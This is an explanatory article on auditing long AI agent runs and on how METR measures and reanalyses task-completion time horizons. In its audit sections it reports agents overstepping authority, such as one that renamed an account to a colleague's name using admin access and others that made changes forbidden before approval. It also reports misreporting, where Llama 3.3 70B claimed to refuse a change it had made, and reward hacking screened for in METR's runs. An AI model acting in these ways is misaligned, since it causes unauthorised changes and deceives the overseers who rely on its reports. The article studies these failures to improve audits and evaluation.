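# Auditing long-running AI agents: task-duration measures and sampling designs for detecting failures

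## What an audit of a long agent run has to detect

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Auditing an agent means using the available record to check whether it did what its user asked and whether it changed anything it should not have. Agents now take on tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, and nobody can read everything they do. Auditors therefore read a sample, and what a sample can reveal depends a lot on what kinds of failure there are to find.

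Auditing a chatbot is comparatively simple because a reviewer, either a person or another AI model instructed to look for problems, can read the whole response, which is perhaps a page of text. An agent fixing a fault in a company's software may take several hundred steps. A step is one action, such as opening a file or running a command, together with its result. A run is all the steps from the instruction to the end, and its trace is the record of those steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that executes tool calls, stores memory and retries failed actions. A trace records the combined behavior of the agent and the harness, so a failure in it may come from either.

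One run shows most of the difficulties. It comes from a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, which Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *TheAgentCompany*, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, go through its log. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. (In what looks like the same episode, Xu and colleagues have the agent renaming "another user", so the two published accounts disagree even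 about which account changed.)

### Measures of length

That run was long by some measures and short by others. Wang and colleagues count 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changes to anything outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message.

At least five measures of a run's length are in use, and an auditor needs each for a different reason. Human time is how long a skilled person takes to do the same task, and it indicates how demanding the task is. Elapsed time is how long the agent runs, and so how long it may go without anyone stepping in. The numbers of steps and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) largely determine how much a review costs. The fifth measure is the number of changes the agent makes to outside systems. Most lasting harm can occur through these changes, and a run may contain very few of them.

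Even a figure such as "200 steps" means little unless the reader knows what was counted. Xu and colleagues count each call to the model as one step, and by that count their best-scoring agent averaged about 27 steps per task. The log of the Alex Turner run contains 201 events for 98 actions, so counting events instead of actions would roughly double its step count.

The measures also diverge. Wang and colleagues give the example of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple. Elapsed time and token count depend heavily on which agent does the work, while the time a person would need for the task stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking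 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the new model used a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks in the same harness.

A long run can also be a sign of failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run contains, and note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. An auditor who picks the longest runs will therefore tend to select agents that got stuck. In the Alex Turner run, about four in five actions drawn at random will be waiting.

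The time horizon is the measure that gets the most public attention. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a statistical fit predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Time horizons are easy to misread, as MIT Technology Review said of the best-known plot of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR, the nonprofit that publishes the plot, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would spend two and a half hours on a ten-hour task,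 and if its 50% horizon were ten hours, it would still have about an even chance of failing. The time horizon also does not measure what else the agent changed along the way.

METR treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A reviewer who samples from the work can judge any one of the mathematics solutions alone, but may be unable to judge a late fix without seeing the earlier ones.

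### Task failure and damage

An agent can fail to do its task or do something harmful or unauthorised, and either can happen without the other. Wang and colleagues define a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the outcome the user wants, I the conditions that must stay true throughout, A the set of actions the agent has authority to take, and B its budget. The agent completes the task if G holds in the final state. It completes the task compliantly only if every action also belongs to A and the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. An agent that stops and asks for help may fail to achieve G without harming anyone. The Alex Turner run failed in both ways, because no server was running at the end and the agent wrote to the user directory, which A did not include.

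Under this definition, completion depends only on how a run ends, whereas compliance depends on every action. A reviewer who checks only part of a run can therefore find a violation, but can't establish that the agent complied throughout.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measures damage separately from success in 2,128 runs by nine models on simulated business databases. It counts a wrong result that the agent had authority to produce as task failure, and limits damage to irreversible changes outside the task's scope. These include deletions, sent messages and changes pushed past an approval board, since resetting the field later does not supply the missing approval. But reversible changes can also go unnoticed. An administrator could have restored the account name in a minute, but only after someone noticed the change. For an audit, it therefore seems better to count any harmful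 or unauthorised change as damage and to treat reversibility as part of its severity.

How to score severity is less settled. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) counts only the loss that survives the database's own undo function. Khurdi grades each change by the kind of tool that made it, so one run that reassigned 189 cases outside its scope is, oddly, still rated low severity.

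A good success score can miss serious damage. In Khurdi's main task, the agent was not to make a change until a Change Advisory Board approved it. The three models that Khurdi had kept aside for the confirmatory test did damage in 20 runs, and the benchmark's own checker scored 18 of those as successes. It checked only whether an incident had reopened and whether the pending change was still at the right stage, but in those 18 runs the agents had edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes. Across all seven models that did damage on this task, the checker passed 19 of 39 damaging runs. Khurdi wrote the tasks to provoke damage, so the counts don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, but they are decent evidence that a checker written around the goal will miss harm done elsewhere.

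In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes, a run succeeds if the final database matches a target state. If the comparison covers the whole database, a stray edit makes the run fail. But the result is a single pass or fail, so it does not distinguish a booking the agent never made from one it wrongly cancelled.

### The two conditions for detection

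An audit detects a failure only if the audit sample (the runs or parts of runs chosen for review) contains the failure and the reviewer recognises it. The probability of detection is therefore the probability that the sample contains the failure multiplied by the recognition rate, which is the probability that a reviewer notices a failure in material that contains it. If the sample contains the failure half the time and the recognition rate is 60%, the audit detects the failure 30% of the time. Reading more steps makes the sample more likely to contain the failure but does not by itself raise the recognition rate.

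Selecting a chatbot's answer for review is enough to meet the first condition, but selecting part of a run may not be. If each of the two outside changes in the Alex Turner run took one action, a random sample of ten of the 98 actions would include at least one of those two actions only about one time in five.

Some failures are visible in a single step, while others show only across several. Any reviewer who knows that the task did not call for deleting the customer table can spot the command that deletes it. The renaming of the account is nearly as obvious. But "Still waiting for a reply" is a sensible thing to report once. It becomes a failure only when it follows a message to the wrong person and goes on for 81 turns, so the reviewer needs to see the message and at least some of the waiting. Chen and colleagues list other failures that tests of single steps do not reveal: losing track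 of an earlier decision, drifting from the goal, and declaring a half-finished job done. If recognising a failure takes two particular steps, a reviewer who reads a random half of a long trace will see both only about a quarter of the time.

Some failures show most reliably in the final state of the system the agent worked on. Khurdi found that in 12 of 16 runs on the approval-board task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but declared that it had refused. A grader who relied on the declaration would have passed all twelve. A reviewer who saw the tool calls would be more likely to catch the change, but comparing the database before and after the run shows conclusively whether it was made. These false refusals were largely limited to one model. Two models from other families did damage in 16 runs of the same task, and only one of those runs included a refusal.

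On that task, the benchmark's checker failed only the second condition. It processed every run, so no failure escaped the sample, but it marked just 2 of the 20 damaging runs as failed, a recognition rate of 10%. Checking more runs would not have improved that rate.

### Three aims of an audit

What the sample must contain also depends on whether the auditor wants to find at least one failure, estimate how often failures occur, or locate the step where a particular failure began. A sample that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

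An auditor who only needs to show that an agent failed at least once needs just one confirmed case, and can look wherever failure seems likely, such as in deletions, outgoing messages and suspiciously long runs. In the Alex Turner run, a filter for outside changes would cut 98 actions to two, both of them wrong. Finding no failures proves much less because, as Khurdi stresses, one clean run is a single sample of what an agent might do.

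An auditor estimating a failure rate does not have that freedom. An auditor who looks mainly at suspicious runs will overestimate the rate unless the calculation corrects for each run's chance of selection. Missed failures lower the estimate. If 4% of runs contain a failure and reviewers notice 60% of them, the audit will report 2.4%, assuming no false alarms. The rate also needs a unit. The failure rate in the Alex Turner example is one in one by runs, two in two by outside changes, and two in 98 by actions if only those changes count as failures. All three are correct, but a reader who mistakes the rate per action for the rate per run will think the agent was about fifty times safer than it was.

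To locate the start of a failure, an auditor who already knows that the run failed needs an unbroken stretch of trace leading back from the visible problem. Scattered steps are a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. Here the fault was the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The error was its false assumption, carried from turn to turn, that it had asked Alex Turner, and the failure was a missing server.

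Where a failure began is often open to dispute. In 88 failed runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the origin chosen by their AI annotator with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, and the AI's origin came earlier in 37 of them. The choice of origin affects the remedy. An auditor who traced the Alex Turner failure back only to the waiting might recommend a time limit, which would have ended the run sooner but left the account under the wrong name.

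## How time horizons are measured

To measure a time horizon, METR gives an agent a large set of tasks, records how often it succeeds at each, and fits a curve relating success to the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since applied it to larger sets of tasks. Choices in the procedure can change a model's result by more than the gap between that model and its predecessor. The procedure also includes a small audit, because METR has to check that the agents didn't cheat.

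### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with eight hours allotted for each. The other 66 are single actions that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these because early models such as GPT-3 failed every task that took a person more than a minute, and the other two collections could not measure such short horizons.

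The tasks in between look more like ordinary technical work. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

Each task has to be self-contained. The agent gets written instructions and any files it needs, and a program can score the result. Someone has completed every task at least once, which shows that the instructions are sufficient. These requirements make the comparison between people and agents fairer, but they exclude much of what makes a job hard. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2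 of the 16 and none had more than eight, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to affect the length of time horizons more than their growth rate.

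A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### Timing people

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

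Of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. For a typical task, METR uses only the successful times and takes their geometric mean. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean therefore reduces the influence of one very slow person. Its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the times, which suits a curve that uses log time.

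Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because those who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, adds that the method treats each average as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts.

In RE-Bench, people had about eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts each task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. METR had no successful timing for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, so it estimated those times from informal test runs and the times of similar tasks.

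Estimated human task times can distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source software faults for which annotators estimated how long humans would take, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of models released in 2024 doubled every 104 days. The annotators had underestimated times most for the easiest tasks, which probably made the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerated the growth.

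How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours.

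### Running and scoring the agent

For each new model, METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, up to a limit on time and tokens, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. The 2025 paper used eight runs per task.

A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Others have a continuous score, such as how far the agent reduced a model's error, and for these METR sets the pass mark at human performance. An agent that gets most of the way to that mark still fails. Kwa and colleagues note that this matters most on hard tasks such as RE-Bench, where the models of early 2025 usually made only partial progress.

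Automatic scoring is open to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might make it return a stored answer. METR looks for reward hacking with language models and keyword searches, and its staff also flag runs by hand. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out would look less capable than it is. The runs alone should take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and reviews an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

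In this audit, software screens the runs and people concentrate on the suspicious ones, so the result depends heavily on how many reward hacks the software catches. A reward hack that neither the software nor a person flags stays in the data as a success and lengthens the measured horizon. The review is also designed to find false successes rather than damage, so an agent that completed its task but deleted something unrelated along the way would normally still pass, as most of the damaging runs did in Khurdi's confirmatory test.

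To learn why agents fail, Kwa and colleagues at METR read traces of failed runs and sorted them by type of failure, covering 31 runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent using OpenAI's later model o1. The GPT-4 agent kept repeating a failed action in 12 runs, compared with two for the o1 agent. But the o1 agent abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without checking it in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The o1 agent's failures came on harder tasks, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable. If the change is real, it makes review harder, because anyone skimming a trace can spot a command that fails repeatedly, while an unchecked answer may look like finished work.

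### The curve and its horizons

At this point METR has a human time t for every task and a set of passes and fails for every model. It fits this curve to each model's results:

p = logistic(β(log h − log t)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and log is the natural logarithm. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

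Equivalently, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. An agent then succeeds two thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon, one third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon, and one fifth of the time on tasks four times as long.

The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from how well people answer it. METR instead fixes a task's difficulty in advance as the time it takes humans, so it can express an agent's ability in hours. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents, which is true on average. In the 2025 suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates, averaged across models. Individual tasks still deviate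 considerably from the curve, and different models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fits more flexible curves that don't assume difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The curve also gives horizons for success rates other than 50%. To find the task length t at which an agent should succeed with probability p, rearrange the second form of the equation:

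1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β

(t/h)^β = 1/p − 1

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 10 × (1/0.8 − 1), or 2.5 hours, and a 99% horizon of 10 × (1/0.99 − 1), or about 0.1 hours (six minutes). To succeed 99% of the time on ten-hour tasks, the agent would need a 50% horizon of 990 hours.

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, had a β very close to 1. Differences of this size matter little at 80% and a lot at 99%, as these values for a ten-hour horizon show:

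| Success probability | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes | 67 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |

METR does not report 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks to measure one accurately, including very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If a faulty scorer made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would pass only 98% of them. There would be no task length at which it succeeded 99% of the time, but the formula would still produce a 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which doubled every 212 and 213 days respectively in the 2025 paper. That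 seems reasonable, but the trend does not show how long a 99% horizon is.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average over tasks of about that length, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent passed about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. The curve compares whole tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show when in a run an agent is likely to fail.

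### Weights and confidence intervals

Many of the tasks come in families, such as making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one. An agent that can do one will often manage the other, so nine crossword tasks provide less information than nine unrelated tasks. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Nine crosswords count for a third of a task each, or three tasks in total, which is a compromise between counting them as nine tasks and as one. Kwa and colleagues report that the trend is not sensitive to the choice of weights.

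METR uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data, to estimate how much a time horizon depends on the particular tasks and runs used to measure it. For each resample, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each of those families and runs from each of those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

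The resampling has three stages because eight runs of the same task are not independent tests of ability. If METR drew all the runs from a single pool, the interval would be too narrow. The intervals are wide largely because tasks that take humans the same time vary so much in difficulty for agents. A suite that happened to contain tasks that agents find easy would lengthen every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the trend than about any single model's horizon.

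Intervals get much wider once an agent passes nearly every task. Under the logistic model, the information that one run provides about h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes and 94% of the tasks that take them between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. If β is known, the 82 shortest tasks together provide only about as much information as six tasks at which the agent has an even chance, so the post exaggerates slightly when it puts their extra information at roughly zero.

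Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. At the low end of the interval, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person most of a working day, and at the high end, one that would take over a week and a half of work. A company would probably want to supervise the agent differently in those two cases.

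### From 170 tasks to 228

METR had few tasks on which strong models still failed, and in January 2026 it released an enlarged suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly where the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. METR also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The following figures come from METR, with 95% intervals in brackets:

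| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), 50% horizon | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
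| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to the change of software. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This is reassuring but a fairly weak test, because the two suites share most of their tasks. An independent set of tasks could have moved the results further.

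METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The new suite also made the trend since 2023 steeper, because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.

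The most worrying figures in the table are for long tasks, whose number more than doubled while the number that METR had timed with people fell from six to five. The original six may well have been RE-Bench tasks, which count as eight hours by definition. The extra tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the bootstrap only resamples tasks, so the intervals don't account for errors in the human times. If METR had estimated every long task at twice its true length, horizons in that range would be roughly twice as long as they should be.

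In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains extreme values when fitting a curve. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. As agents pass more of the suite, the results depend more on curve-fitting choices like this one.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

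### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It presents new evaluations of publicly available models, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original.

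*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in METR's newer task suite are estimates. In the 2025 suite, only about one task in eight relied on an estimate. METR probably uses more estimates now because long tasks are expensive to time. Timing three people once each on a task that takes a work month (167 hours, as Kwa and colleagues count it) would take about 500 hours of paid work, even if all three succeeded. That is a fifth of all the human time behind the 2025 paper.

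Faisal, citing The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (about 40 hours). This is far beyond the point at which the previous suite became unreliable. Faisal gives no success rate or confidence interval for the figure, so it's best taken as a rough indication of scale.

The same report puts the current doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months). This is much shorter than the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025, but it does not clearly show a recent acceleration. The choice of starting date affects the estimate more than the update does. Version 1.1 gave 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval that includes 110, and 89 days for models since 2024.

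Time horizons have grown faster than METR's early projection. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would exceed one work month between late 2028 and early 2031. If it starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a work month in mid-2027.

METR also tested work that depends on judgment, where a program cannot simply check the answer. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff judged none good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was evidently lower than what METR would need for its own research.

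In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be the more relevant result for auditing, since an AI reviewer reading a long trace also has to judge reasoning that no program can score. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The update includes too few of them to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

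## How well time horizons hold up under reanalysis and in real work

During 2026 several statisticians, some of them working with METR, refitted the time-horizon data in different ways. On METR's tasks, the rate at which horizons grow changes little under any reasonable method. The estimated horizon of a single strong agent depends much more on the method, and equally defensible choices can halve it. Neither number applies directly to the work that companies give their agents, for which there is less evidence, most of it less favorable to the agents.

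### The shape of the curve

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives the most thorough check of the curve in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He starts with the regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March of that year. The old fit penalised β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Nearly all the tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak agent, flattening tends to shorten the estimated horizon.

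Even with the corrected curve, better results can lower a model's time horizon. When Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not really done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fit penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds −log(0.001), or 6.9, to the loss, ten times as much as a failure where it predicted 50%. A few careless errors on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which can lengthen the horizon. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve's far end.

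Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, others have thicker tails, and a few average the success rates of tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare them, he left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results for that family. The best predictor gave every AI model the same slope (β), so estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

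The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks. When Barry dropped them, most models' 50% horizons moved up or down by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

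Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, although the fall looks like the result of leaked answers. Barry suspects that the fall just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result, because RE-Bench rewards optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. If he is right, the problem is harder to fix than a leak, because METR could replace leaked tasks but would need many more long tasks to stop a handful of them from deciding the result.

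### Errors in the human times

Barry compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true value. Averaging four successful attempts should narrow that range to a factor of about 1.7. Where METR had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it, 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates.

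These errors can bias the horizons. Suppose a suite contains many four-hour tasks and few longer ones. By chance, METR will record some of the four-hour tasks as taking 12 hours. An agent that can do four-hour tasks will pass them, and those passes will count as successes at 12 hours. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long on average, which lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Long tasks recorded as short add failures at durations where success is otherwise likely, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

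Barry capped every task's human completion time at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated times can't explain the long horizons.

His other test uses SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the errors out of the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. He measured the added noise as a multiple, λ, of the variance that he thinks the data already contain. The original data are at λ = 0, and he fitted this relationship to the results:

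h(λ) = h(0) × e^(bλ)

Here h(λ) is the horizon after adding noise and b is the rate at which noise lengthens it. Data with no errors would be at λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is h(0) × e^(−b). For Opus 4.6, the correction gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. This implies that b is about 0.45, so doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average.

The extrapolation from λ = 0 to λ = −1 can't be checked, because no data exist below λ = 0. Even above λ = 0, the results vary a lot. When Barry doubled the noise, individual simulations ranged from no change to a horizon 150% longer. He thinks errors in human times may inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but he can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. The correction hardly mattered for models before Opus 4.5.

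These are the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6. The two approximate figures follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, SIMEX-corrected | Private tasks, SIMEX-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

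Barry defends the published figures by arguing that reasonable analytical choices generally keep the estimate inside METR's confidence intervals. This is true of the choices taken one at a time, but the changes in the table all lower the estimated horizon, and together they more than halve it, to about the bottom of the 5.3 to 66 hour interval that Cotra gives.

However, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in November 2026 and found that one correction, accounting for people's failed attempts, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry had listed this among the changes he hadn't yet been able to make. The published horizon of a strong agent could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it isn't clear that it is too long overall.

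### Why the doubling time survives

ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of an error that shifts all the human times in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

If every recorded human time is 2.3 times the true time, every log horizon is too high by log 2.3. The slope of the trend line, which sets the doubling time, does not change. An error changes the slope only if its proportional size varies with task length. If the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to the power k, the true horizon is proportional to the published horizon raised to the same power, and the true doubling time is the published one divided by k.

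ErnestScribbler points to a bias that could affect the trend but can't be detected from the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, which would understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones. With k = 1.1, the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the published one, but the recorded times would have to understate ten-hour tasks by nearly twice as much as one-minute tasks. A bias that large is possible, but it would change the trend only slightly.

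In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, using a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. The agreement is good evidence that METR's statistics didn't create the trend, but both analyses use the same tasks, so it doesn't show that the trend would appear on different ones.

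The data also can't show whether growth is exponential or faster. Moss fitted four kinds of trend, and all matched past results about equally well. Steady exponential growth gave a central estimate of September 2028 for a 50% horizon of one work month, while an accelerating trend gave November 2027. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that results going back to 2019 would probably fit best with exponential or only slightly faster growth. Moss added those results and still couldn't tell which trend was right. If the week-long tasks in METR's November update are anywhere near a 50% horizon, September 2028 already looks too late.

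Because the trend is long-standing, errors in the level of time horizons also matter less for forecasting than for supervision. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about a year if each doubling takes 110 days. Someone predicting when agents will manage month-long projects may be able to tolerate that error, but a manager deciding today whether to leave an agent alone with a ten-hour task can't.

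### Equal multiples are not equal steps

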